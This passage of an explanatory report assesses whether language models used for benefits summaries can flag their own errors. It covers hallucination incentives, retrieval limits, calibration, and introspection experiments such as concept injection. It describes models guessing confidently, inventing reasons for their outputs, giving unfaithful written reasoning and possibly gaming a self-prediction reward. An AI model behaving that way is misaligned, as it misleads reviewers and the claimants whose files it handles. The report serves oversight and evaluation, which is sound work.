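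The weak point in this argument is the step from tests to training. Kalai and colleagues plausibly claim that developers choose data and methods that raise benchmark scores, but did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". In its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

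A narrower experiment in the *Nature* version tests whether the scoring rule makes a known remedy look good or bad. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, then abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Judging from the scores, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions. But its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the remedy. When the question stated the scoring rule, which the paper calls an "open rubric", the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they answered too often even when told the penalty.

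Scoring practice has started to change slightly. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in the technical report that Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 4.6 model in 2026. The score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. They still described accuracy as the dominant headline figure. Two days after their paper came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. According to the website Live in the Future, a secondary source, the model set a record of 57% accuracy on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, but gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten when a question was beyond its knowledge.

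### Whether a model has to hallucinate

Live in the Future calls that result "structurally inevitable" and credits the *Nature* paper with explaining why. Kalai and colleagues, who wrote the paper, reject this reading. They say hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and never hallucinates because it says "I don't know" to everything else.

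Xu and colleagues (2024), as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises them, prove that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers, so "I don't know" also counts wherever the function gives an answer. The proof therefore rules out a model that can answer everything correctly, but it doesn't show that a model must make things up, which would be more worrying for a benefits office. Kalai and Vempala's earlier result has a different limitation. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework counts a statement as true only if the source of the training documents contains it, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

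*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) is the most direct reply to the incentive theory. It argues that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, represents only statistical relations between tokens, must always continue the text, and cannot detect when it has run out of facts. On this view, better scoring might teach the model to write "I don't know" more often, but only as another pattern of words, and the model still could not determine when to abstain.

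The SimpleQA figures are evidence against that last claim. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it answered almost everything, but the share of questions it got right rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. About 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given without being pushed. Whatever the internal cause, it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Its abstentions were still far from a reliable guide, because more than half of the answers it gave when free to abstain were wrong.

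Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing when they say that incentives can't supply a missing fact. They propose a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. It resembles the database in Kalai and colleagues' counterexample and has the same limit, because somebody must first put the facts into the store. A benefits office could do that for payment rates, but could hardly do it for the contents of every doctor's letter.

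So models fail to give warning partly because of how they are trained and scored, and developers could make other choices. How much those would help depends on how well a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports hallucinations with high certainty across models and tasks. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) found that training small models to predict their own accuracy may not teach them to detect confident errors in unfamiliar subjects. Abstention also has a drawback, since an assistant that leaves 63% of questions unanswered would send a lot of work back to the staff.

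### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind GOV.UK Chat, deals with missing facts more directly. If a search finds the page with the current rate of a benefit, the model can use that rate even if it wasn't in the training data. The reviewer also gets a source to check. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations.

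They also warn that search does not fully solve the problem. When a search finds no confident answer, the usual scoring used in training still rewards guessing. A model can also make mistakes about information in the prompt itself. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. This is probably because the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1.

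Training data can also cause a model to misread a source. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes 2023 research which found that models may judge a statement by whether it appeared in their training data instead of by the text in front of them. For example, if a benefits office raises a savings limit, a model may find the new figure in a search but still put the old one in a letter, because it was trained on thousands of older web pages that give the old figure.

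Omissions are harder to spot, and the theory barely covers them. Kalai and colleagues count a text as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so a medical summary that leaves out an allergy could pass as valid. Retrieval can add further omissions. A search for passages close in meaning to "Can I claim while studying?" may find the general rule but miss an exception on a page about carers, leaving the model to write an accurate summary of incomplete material.

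The definition also treats a summary with one small slip the same as one that is wrong throughout, but it shows how errors build up in longer texts. If a summary makes forty statements and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, about a third of such summaries will contain at least one error. Retrieval may make each statement more likely to be right, but the model still has many chances to make a mistake in a long summary.

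A model can also attach sources to the wrong statements. If it writes its own citations, it generates them like any other text, so it may cite the wrong page for a true statement or a real page for a false one. An office can reduce this problem by having ordinary software insert links from the search results, which at least ensures that every linked page exists. Someone still has to open the page to see whether it supports the statement, even though an official link can make the statement look already checked.

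## How far a model's stated confidence tracks its errors

If a model's confidence dropped whenever it made an error, reviewers could read the low-confidence outputs closely and spend little time on the rest. An official can easily get a model's stated confidence by asking for a percentage or a yes or no, and some suppliers let programmers look up the probability of each token. It is harder to find out whether these measures help identify errors. Researchers have reached conclusions that look almost opposite, partly because they use "calibration" for two different properties.

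### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a thousand answers and about 800 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

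ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of zero means confidence and accuracy agree in every bin.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of right answers that meet a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers that meet it, for every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) treats anything from 0.5 to 0.7 as low to marginal.

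A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose three models each write a month's 10,000 summaries for the invented benefits office, and each makes 500 material errors.

| Model | Confidence it gives | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for every summary | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 97.5% for 8,000 summaries (200 wrong), 85% for 2,000 (300 wrong) | 0 | 0.71 |
| C | 60% for every right summary, 50% for every wrong one | 0.405 | 1 |

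Model A is perfectly calibrated because its stated confidence is 95% for every summary and 95% of them are right, but that doesn't help a reviewer choose which ones to read. Model C's percentages are far off, yet sorting its summaries by confidence would put all 500 errors at the bottom. An office that has to choose what to read needs discrimination, meaning confidence that is lower for wrong summaries than for right ones. Calibration helps the office decide whether the summaries are good enough to use, though it could also learn that by checking a sample.

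### Tests of existing models

The older, more hopeful evidence is mostly about calibration. Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) is the usual starting point, and later researchers cite it as showing that large models are reasonably well calibrated. That finding is about averages, and the models tested are now several generations old.

A model asked how confident it is may simply imitate the expressions of confidence and doubt in its training text. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by adapting a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a test they expect to fail. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The aim is to maximize the team's correct answers. Ackerman had already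 tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong.

He used 447 hard science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. A model might pass on a question because it was long or came from a difficult subject, so he statistically removed the effect of clues like these. He then measured how closely the models' choices, after this adjustment, matched their earlier results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The highest score among the 17 models was 0.3. Many models scored above zero by more than chance would explain, but few did so on all four sets of questions. Newer models tended to do better.

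Some of the weakness came from the limited information available to the models. Where Ackerman could get token probabilities, their AUC ranged from 0.5 to 0.75, so even a model that used them perfectly would have passed on many questions it could answer. When he compared the models' choices with the spread of their token probabilities, rather than with whether they were right, the best match rose to nearly 0.5. Some models were also very reluctant to use a teammate, even one that had got everything right.

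In a stricter test, Moran and Whiting (2026, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*) gave 20 models between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model whether it could answer each question, yes or no, and separately recorded whether it answered correctly. They say they measured calibration, but they use the word to mean how well a model's predictions separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which is discrimination.

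One study tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities or only a general sense of which questions are hard. It compared models in pairs. If one model says it can answer a question and another says it cannot, the first should do better, provided each is reporting on itself. The study scored this relationship from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship. The average was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Even these small effects disappeared when the comparison included only models of similar overall accuracy. The paper reports that Claude's self-assessments were "just as likely to describe Gemini's actual performance as its own".

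Another set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072 and some pairs above 0.3. Moran and Whiting found that models trained to reason were often solving the problem before they said whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge because the model is reporting the result of an attempt. The warning might still be useful to an office, but the office would have to pay for the attempt.

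Even without private self-knowledge, models that all recognised the same files as hard could help reviewers decide where to start. But Moran and Whiting also found that the models' shared sense of difficulty was weakest where it would be most useful. On the general-knowledge questions, the models' shared confidence had a correlation of 0.59 with their shared performance, but this fell to 0.23 when the researchers left out questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

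They also picked a typical model for each benchmark, and a second for general knowledge, then asked each model the confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. The AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for a Gemini Flash model on legal questions to 0.73 for GPT-4o on general knowledge. In six of the seven cases, the average answer across all the models predicted a model's success better than its own answers did.

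Their most practical finding is that the text a model writes before giving a yes-or-no judgement can contain signs of trouble that the judgement doesn't reflect. A simple program counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" in this text, and also used basic features of the question. It beat the model's own judgement on three of the six benchmarks, and reached an AUC of 0.79 on the legal questions. To build a program like this, an office would first need a good number of outputs that people had already marked right or wrong.

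Ackerman reports limited metacognition and Moran and Whiting report no individuated metacognition, yet their AUCs cover almost the same range. They disagree mainly about what should count as metacognition. Suppose a model has learned that language models in general do badly on obscure treaties. It could do fairly well in Ackerman's game, unless his controls removed that clue. Moran and Whiting would give it no credit, because the other models have learned the same thing. Moran and Whiting also asked models only for a yes or no, whereas Ackerman gave models a reason to act on their uncertainty.

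### How many errors a yes or no would catch

Park and colleagues tested three more recent commercial models, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a set of trivia questions. They asked each question in one conversation and, in a separate one, asked whether the model knew the answer. It is easy to misread results like these. A model that gets 90% of the questions right can predict its own results 90% of the time just by claiming to know everything. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

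d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers it claimed to know) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers it claimed to know)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that claims to know everything equally often, whether it is right or wrong, gets a d′ of zero. Park and colleagues describe a value of about 1 as moderate. Their published percentages also make it possible to work out how many of the errors each model would have flagged:

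| Model | Wrong answers | Questions it said it did not know | Share of its wrong answers among these | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 14.8% | 7.4% | 23% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.3% | 3.7% | 12% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8% | 17.8% | 47% | 0.95 |

Gemini 3 Flash predicted its own results correctly 91% of the time, the highest rate of the three models, but flagged only about one in eight of its errors. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same d′ (a measure of how well a model separates its errors from its correct answers), yet Claude flagged twice the share of its errors because it flagged questions much more readily. But Claude correctly answered 82% of the questions it had flagged. An office could change a model's instructions so that it flags more errors and more correct answers, or fewer of both, without making it any better at recognising its errors.

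### Impossible questions and tasks not yet started

A benefits file may lack a fact that the summary needs. The nearest test of whether a model would notice is MetaMedQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions from Griot and colleagues (2025). As Liu and colleagues describe it, some questions are about invented concepts, some are malformed and some have altered answers, so a good response is sometimes to say that the question has no answer or that the model doesn't know it. Liu and colleagues list the study among those that found models unable to recognise the limits of their knowledge, while Ackerman cites it as evidence that models can sometimes report a lack of knowledge. Both descriptions may be fair, because a model that only sometimes notices a missing fact is still unreliable, and in medicine or benefits the gaps it overlooks can cause harm.

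Liu and colleagues' survey cites Barkan and colleagues, who found that leading models could predict better than chance whether they would succeed at a task before starting it. But their predictions did not improve as they became more familiar with a task, and models trained to reason predicted no better than the others. Cash and colleagues found that models were mostly overconfident and, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done.

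It isn't clear whether longer reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more accurate. Sha and colleagues, in the same survey, found that writing out long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at judging their own accuracy. Moran and Whiting cite two 2025 studies that found the opposite effect on confidence, which became more accurate as models wrote more before stating it. Until researchers settle this, an office has no good reason to assume that a model that reasons at length gives better warnings.

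### Comparing repeated answers

An office can also measure a model's uncertainty without asking about its confidence, by giving it the same file several times and comparing the results. If the tenancy starts in March in one summary and in May in another, somebody should check the file.

Yax and colleagues use a formula for this kind of agreement that works when there is a fixed list of possible answers:

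consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over them. Suppose there are four possible months, and the model gives March half the probability, April and May a quarter each, and June none. H is then three quarters of its maximum, so the consistency is 0.25. If the model always writes March, the consistency is 1.

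Whole summaries are harder to compare because two of them can use different words for the same facts. Researchers have developed methods that compare meanings instead of wording, and Moran and Whiting say that such sampling methods improve on models' reports of their own confidence. Kalai and colleagues' experiment with repeated answers removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, but in the rest, the model had judged its two answers consistent.

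Repetition therefore cannot detect errors that a model makes every time. If a tenancy began in May but the model always writes March, its consistency is still 1. The same thing can happen if a poor scan makes £6,500 look like £16,500, or if the model firmly learned an old savings limit in training. A model that skips handwritten letters could leave the same letter out of ten summaries of a file, and comparing them would suggest that nothing was wrong.

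A second model may help with errors that only the first one makes, but Moran and Whiting found that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On general knowledge, one shared factor explained about 68% of the variation in their performance. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses, because the models have probably learned from much of the same text. Checking against the original record avoids this problem, provided the record is right.

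### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If existing models give weak warnings of their errors, developers might train them to give better ones. Yax and colleagues tried this with ten open models, all far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They trained each model to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability that it would pick the right option. The questions covered medicine, arithmetic and a range of academic subjects, and the researchers kept some topics out of the training for testing.

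Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the held-out topics. Part of this improvement may come from a change in measurement, since the researchers asked for a number in words before training but read it directly from the model's internal activity afterwards. The trained version could also no longer answer questions, so it worked as a separate gauge of confidence rather than as a model that reported its own confidence more accurately while answering.

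Yax and colleagues then examined whether the gauge was measuring accuracy or consistency. For one model on medical questions, its readings correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and they were often high when the model reliably picked the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from different branches of medicine. Across all the models, readings followed accuracy on questions close to the training material and consistency on questions further away.

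Training can teach a model something about how often it is right on familiar material, but on other material its confidence estimates seem to miss the same errors that comparing repeated answers misses. Yax and colleagues argue that this happens because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal difference between them. If they are right, some errors may be detectable only with evidence from outside the model.

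Park and colleagues are more optimistic. Over many rounds, they made slightly altered copies of a small open model, scored each copy and moved the original towards those that did best. A copy earned two points for a right answer it had claimed to know, none for a wrong answer it had claimed to know, and one for any answer, right or wrong, it had said it didn't know. A wrong answer could therefore never earn more than a right one. This matters because a model rewarded only for predicting its results could score perfectly by getting everything wrong on purpose and saying that it would.

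Park and colleagues trained five models, and d′ rose to about 0.9 or 1.0 in all of them. In Alibaba's three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above all three commercial models. They report that the improvement carried over to other sets of questions, other languages and invented facts they had taught the model beforehand. The trained Qwen model was still wrong 30% of the time when it claimed to know an answer, down from 54%.

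These two training studies conflict less than they appear to. A higher d′ means that a model has become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but it doesn't show how. Consistency is a fairly good guide to accuracy, at least in a competent model, so Park and colleagues' models may have learned to use it more widely. That would fit with Yax and colleagues' finding that this is the part of the training that carries over to new subjects. Either study would justify a benefits office trying such training on its own kind of files, as long as the office separately measured the errors made with high confidence.

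### What the newest models do

None of these experiments covers the leading models as of October 2026. Ackerman tested models released between February 2024 and August 2025, and the newest models in the 2026 studies include GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Independent tests of false answers and abstention are more up to date.

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. At launch, it had 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and business, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. Its net score at the time subtracted wrong answers from right ones and ran from −100 to 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

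*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, is harder for most models because the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. GPT-6 Astra led an earlier version with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1, but scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

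The net score doesn't show the large differences in how models behave when they lack an answer. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to the other 10%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate and puts it at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with the net score, that rate implies that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and left the rest unanswered or partly answered.

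Carbon can hardly have skipped questions at random. If it had skipped 37% of them regardless of what it knew, it would have needed an underlying accuracy of about 93% to get 59% of all the questions right, and no model on the test exceeds 68%. It is therefore hard to maintain that a language model cannot know when it is wrong on factual questions like these. The figures don't show how many of the skipped questions Carbon could have answered correctly.

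A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer. The lowest rate in the current version is 4%, for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. The lowest in the earlier version was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined almost every question it couldn't answer and many it might have answered correctly.

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no access to sources. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 presents the model as an upgrade in coding, mathematics and long professional tasks, but improvement in those areas does not necessarily improve abstention. An office that replaces its model should measure the new one's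 warnings again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that finding no failures in the model's alignment evaluations does not establish reliability across settings.

These tests also measure memory, so a 4% or 11% hallucination rate on quiz questions is not an estimate of how often a summary will be wrong. A model that summarises a benefits file has the facts in front of it, which should make some errors rarer, but it can misread a page or leave one out.

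### Marking doubtful summaries

Suppose the benefits office asks its model, Model B in the earlier table, to mark doubtful summaries. It marks 2,000 of the 10,000 summaries, and these contain 300 of the 500 material errors. The other 200 are in the 8,000 unmarked summaries.

The marks help reviewers find errors. About 15% of the marked summaries contain an error, against 2.5% of the unmarked ones. Checking 2,000 marked summaries would therefore turn up about 300 errors, compared with about 100 in 2,000 picked at random. Still, 85% of the marked summaries contain no error, so a reviewer who expects every marked summary to be wrong may soon stop taking the marks seriously.

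The example slightly overstates how well a model can flag its own errors. Its d′ is about 1.17, higher than any that Park and colleagues measured. In their trivia test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 18% of the questions, nearly as large a share as in the example, but those questions included only 47% of its errors. At that rate, about 265 of the office's 500 errors would be in unmarked summaries.

If the office asked the model to mark 4,000 summaries instead of 2,000, the marks would cover about 400 of the errors, provided the model's confidence follows the bell curves that d′ assumes. The second 2,000 would add only about 100 errors, no more than a random 2,000 would contain, and another 100 would remain unmarked. Reviewers can use the marks to decide where to start, but the marks can't show that the unmarked summaries are safe to leave unread. Somebody has to check a sample of the unmarked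 summaries to estimate how many errors they contain.

The 200 errors in the unmarked summaries will also tend to be ones the model makes confidently and repeatedly. If it always skips handwritten letters, for example, the claimants who send them will have more errors in their summaries and fewer marks to warn of them.

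## Whether a model can observe and explain its own workings

If a reviewer asks why a summary left out a doctor's handwritten letter, the model might reply that the letter only repeated a later report, when in fact the model couldn't read the scan. The office needs to know the real reason because the same problem may affect every claimant whose file contains handwritten documents.

### What would make the explanation true

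If the model would have blamed duplication whatever had gone wrong, its answer isn't introspection, even if duplication happens to be the right explanation.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a genuine report:

- **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the internal state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different description.
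- **Internality:** that influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written. A model that rereads its summary and guesses why a letter is missing is doing nothing the reviewer couldn't do.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers the fact about its own state before it puts it into words.

Accuracy is not enough, since a model can correctly call itself a transformer because its training taught it to. The last condition deals with a subtler case, in which researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The model may answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" was the most likely next word.

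### Planting a concept and asking about it

To check a model's account of its workings, researchers need to know what actually happened inside it. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, dealt with this by making something happen and seeing whether the model reported it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which later layers use. Concept injection changes these numbers directly:

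1. Ask the model to talk about a word such as "bread", and record the activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for many other words. The remaining numbers roughly represent the concept of bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network. Ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Add the bread numbers, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers. In control trials, add nothing.
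5. Count a success only if the model says it detects a thought, names the right concept, reports the detection before it uses the word, and writes coherently.

The order of events in step 5 matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A "yes" was therefore evidence of an injection, but a "no" didn't rule one out, because most injections went undetected. In one failure, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, and the model said it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm.

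To check whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected concepts during unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. When the question didn't mention injection and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the result was much weaker, with only 2 of 50 trials suggesting any awareness of the concept. That question is closer to ordinary office use, where nobody tells the model what kind of problem to look for.

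In another experiment, closer to the reviewer's question, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word, and it made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which is evidence of introspection, but its explanation was false. A reviewer who asks "Did you mean to leave this out?" could likewise get a yes that is based on the model's earlier state but comes with an invented reason.

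Lindsey describes the ability as "highly unreliable" and lists several limits. Each experiment used only one or a few wordings, the injected numbers may carry meanings besides the intended one, and models never encounter anything like an injection in normal use. The experiments verify that the model detected something and named it, but not the colourful details it often added, and they give only indirect evidence for the fourth condition. Opus 4.1 is now several generations old, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about current models.

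### What a detection is evidence of

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude because they have no access to its activations, so they have used open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it did not name the right concept more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had some faint access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify it.

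Even the detections should be discounted somewhat, because at one setting, a Qwen model with an injected concept also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked about the injection itself, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is genuine, at least at some layers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) is more favourable to the models. It reports that, with some prompts, their answers carry information about which concept researchers injected.

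In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) questioned what the models were detecting. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. Singh and colleagues claim only that a general sensitivity to oddness would explain these results equally well, not that models are incapable of introspection.

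There is some evidence that models can report where an injection occurred. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) varied the injection's position while keeping the visible text the same, and found support for a causal link between the injection and the model's report of its position. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) considers such location tasks less open to confusion than yes-or-no questions about whether an injection occurred. The yes-or-no test is especially weak in small models. In those that *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) examined, an injection pushed the model towards "yes" as strongly on an unrelated factual question as on the question about the injection.

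Even a general sense that something is odd would be useful to a benefits office if the model had it whenever it misread a file. These experiments don't test that. The model may also have nothing unusual to detect when the error is one it learned in training, such as an outdated savings limit.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters could not report whether their own computation had been altered. Over more than 78,000 measurements, he altered part of a model's computation, or only pretended to, and asked the model whether anything had changed. The answers were no better than guessing (AUC 0.5007). Yet a simple program that read the activations could tell whether he had intervened, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was inside the model but didn't reach its answer. One model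 gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence fell when Ferrara had altered something (AUC 0.647).

Training can apparently build the missing connection. A model fine-tuned to report such changes made no mistakes in 200 of Ferrara's trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a small trained addition that raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points on concepts it hadn't been trained on, without a meaningful rise in false alarms. The paper also traces detection in Google's Gemma 3 27B to components that respond to the disturbance and suppress others that produce a default "no".

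Before its later training, Gemma said yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. The researchers had a copy of another model from each stage of its training. That model began to tell the difference only when developers trained it to prefer some replies over others. A model's reports about itself therefore depend partly on how its developer taught it to answer.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

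Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested models' self-knowledge without manipulating their activations. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as whether the next number it would give in a sequence was even. Then they trained GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match, without any training to predict the new behaviour.

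Before this training, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behavior rose from 32.6% to only 49.4%. Even trained models failed on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, and a case summary is also a long output.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked about a feature of its answer may work out the answer internally and then read off that feature. That would give it an advantage over an outsider, but Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling rather than introspection. Similarly, a caseworker might correctly predict that she would refuse a claim without realising that the claimant's spelling had influenced her.

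Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models that had no special training for the task. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one small feature, which makes one grammatical and the other not. A model's underlying preference between the two is

Direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

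where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and used the probabilities of its replies to calculate a second score, Meta. If model A can inspect its own knowledge, A's Meta scores should match A's Direct scores more closely than they match those of a near-identical model B, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

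Asking a model which of two sentences was grammatical and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them both usually identified the grammatical sentence, but the two methods agreed only weakly on individual pairs. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more similar, and they matched its own probabilities no better than that similarity would predict.

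This suggests another explanation for Binder and colleagues' result. Llama and GPT-4o differ in so many ways that Llama may have predicted its own behaviour better simply because it is more similar to itself than GPT-4o is. The disagreement is over whether self-knowledge requires a model to predict its own behaviour better than a very similar model can, or only better than a capable but different one. The stricter test seems more relevant for a benefits office. If a very similar model can predict the behaviour equally well, the model's account of itself adds nothing that the supplier couldn't learn by testing another copy.

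### Recognising a name without having the facts

One kind of self-knowledge seems to work without introspection. Lindsey describes his earlier research with colleagues on how a model distinguishes familiar people and things from unfamiliar ones. The mechanism that does this appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. A model can therefore identify something as familiar without retrieving any facts about it.

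This separation could produce a confident error. Suppose an official asks for a letter that says when a famous housing charity closed its hardship fund. The charity's name appeared thousands of times in the training text, so the recognition mechanism responds strongly, but the closing date never appeared. If recognizing the name is enough to stop the model from writing "I don't know", it will produce a date that looks as certain as the name. A model could also make the opposite mistake and decline to answer a question about an obscure charity even though it learned the answer.

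Singh and colleagues cite psychological research in which people also judged their own memory by cues such as familiarity rather than by what they could remember. A reviewer therefore has reason to check an unusual detail about a well-known organisation as carefully as one about an unknown organisation, even when the confidence score is high, since the score might reflect familiarity with the name.

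### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Some products show users the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Unlike an explanation the model gives afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer. But it may leave out other things that affected the answer.

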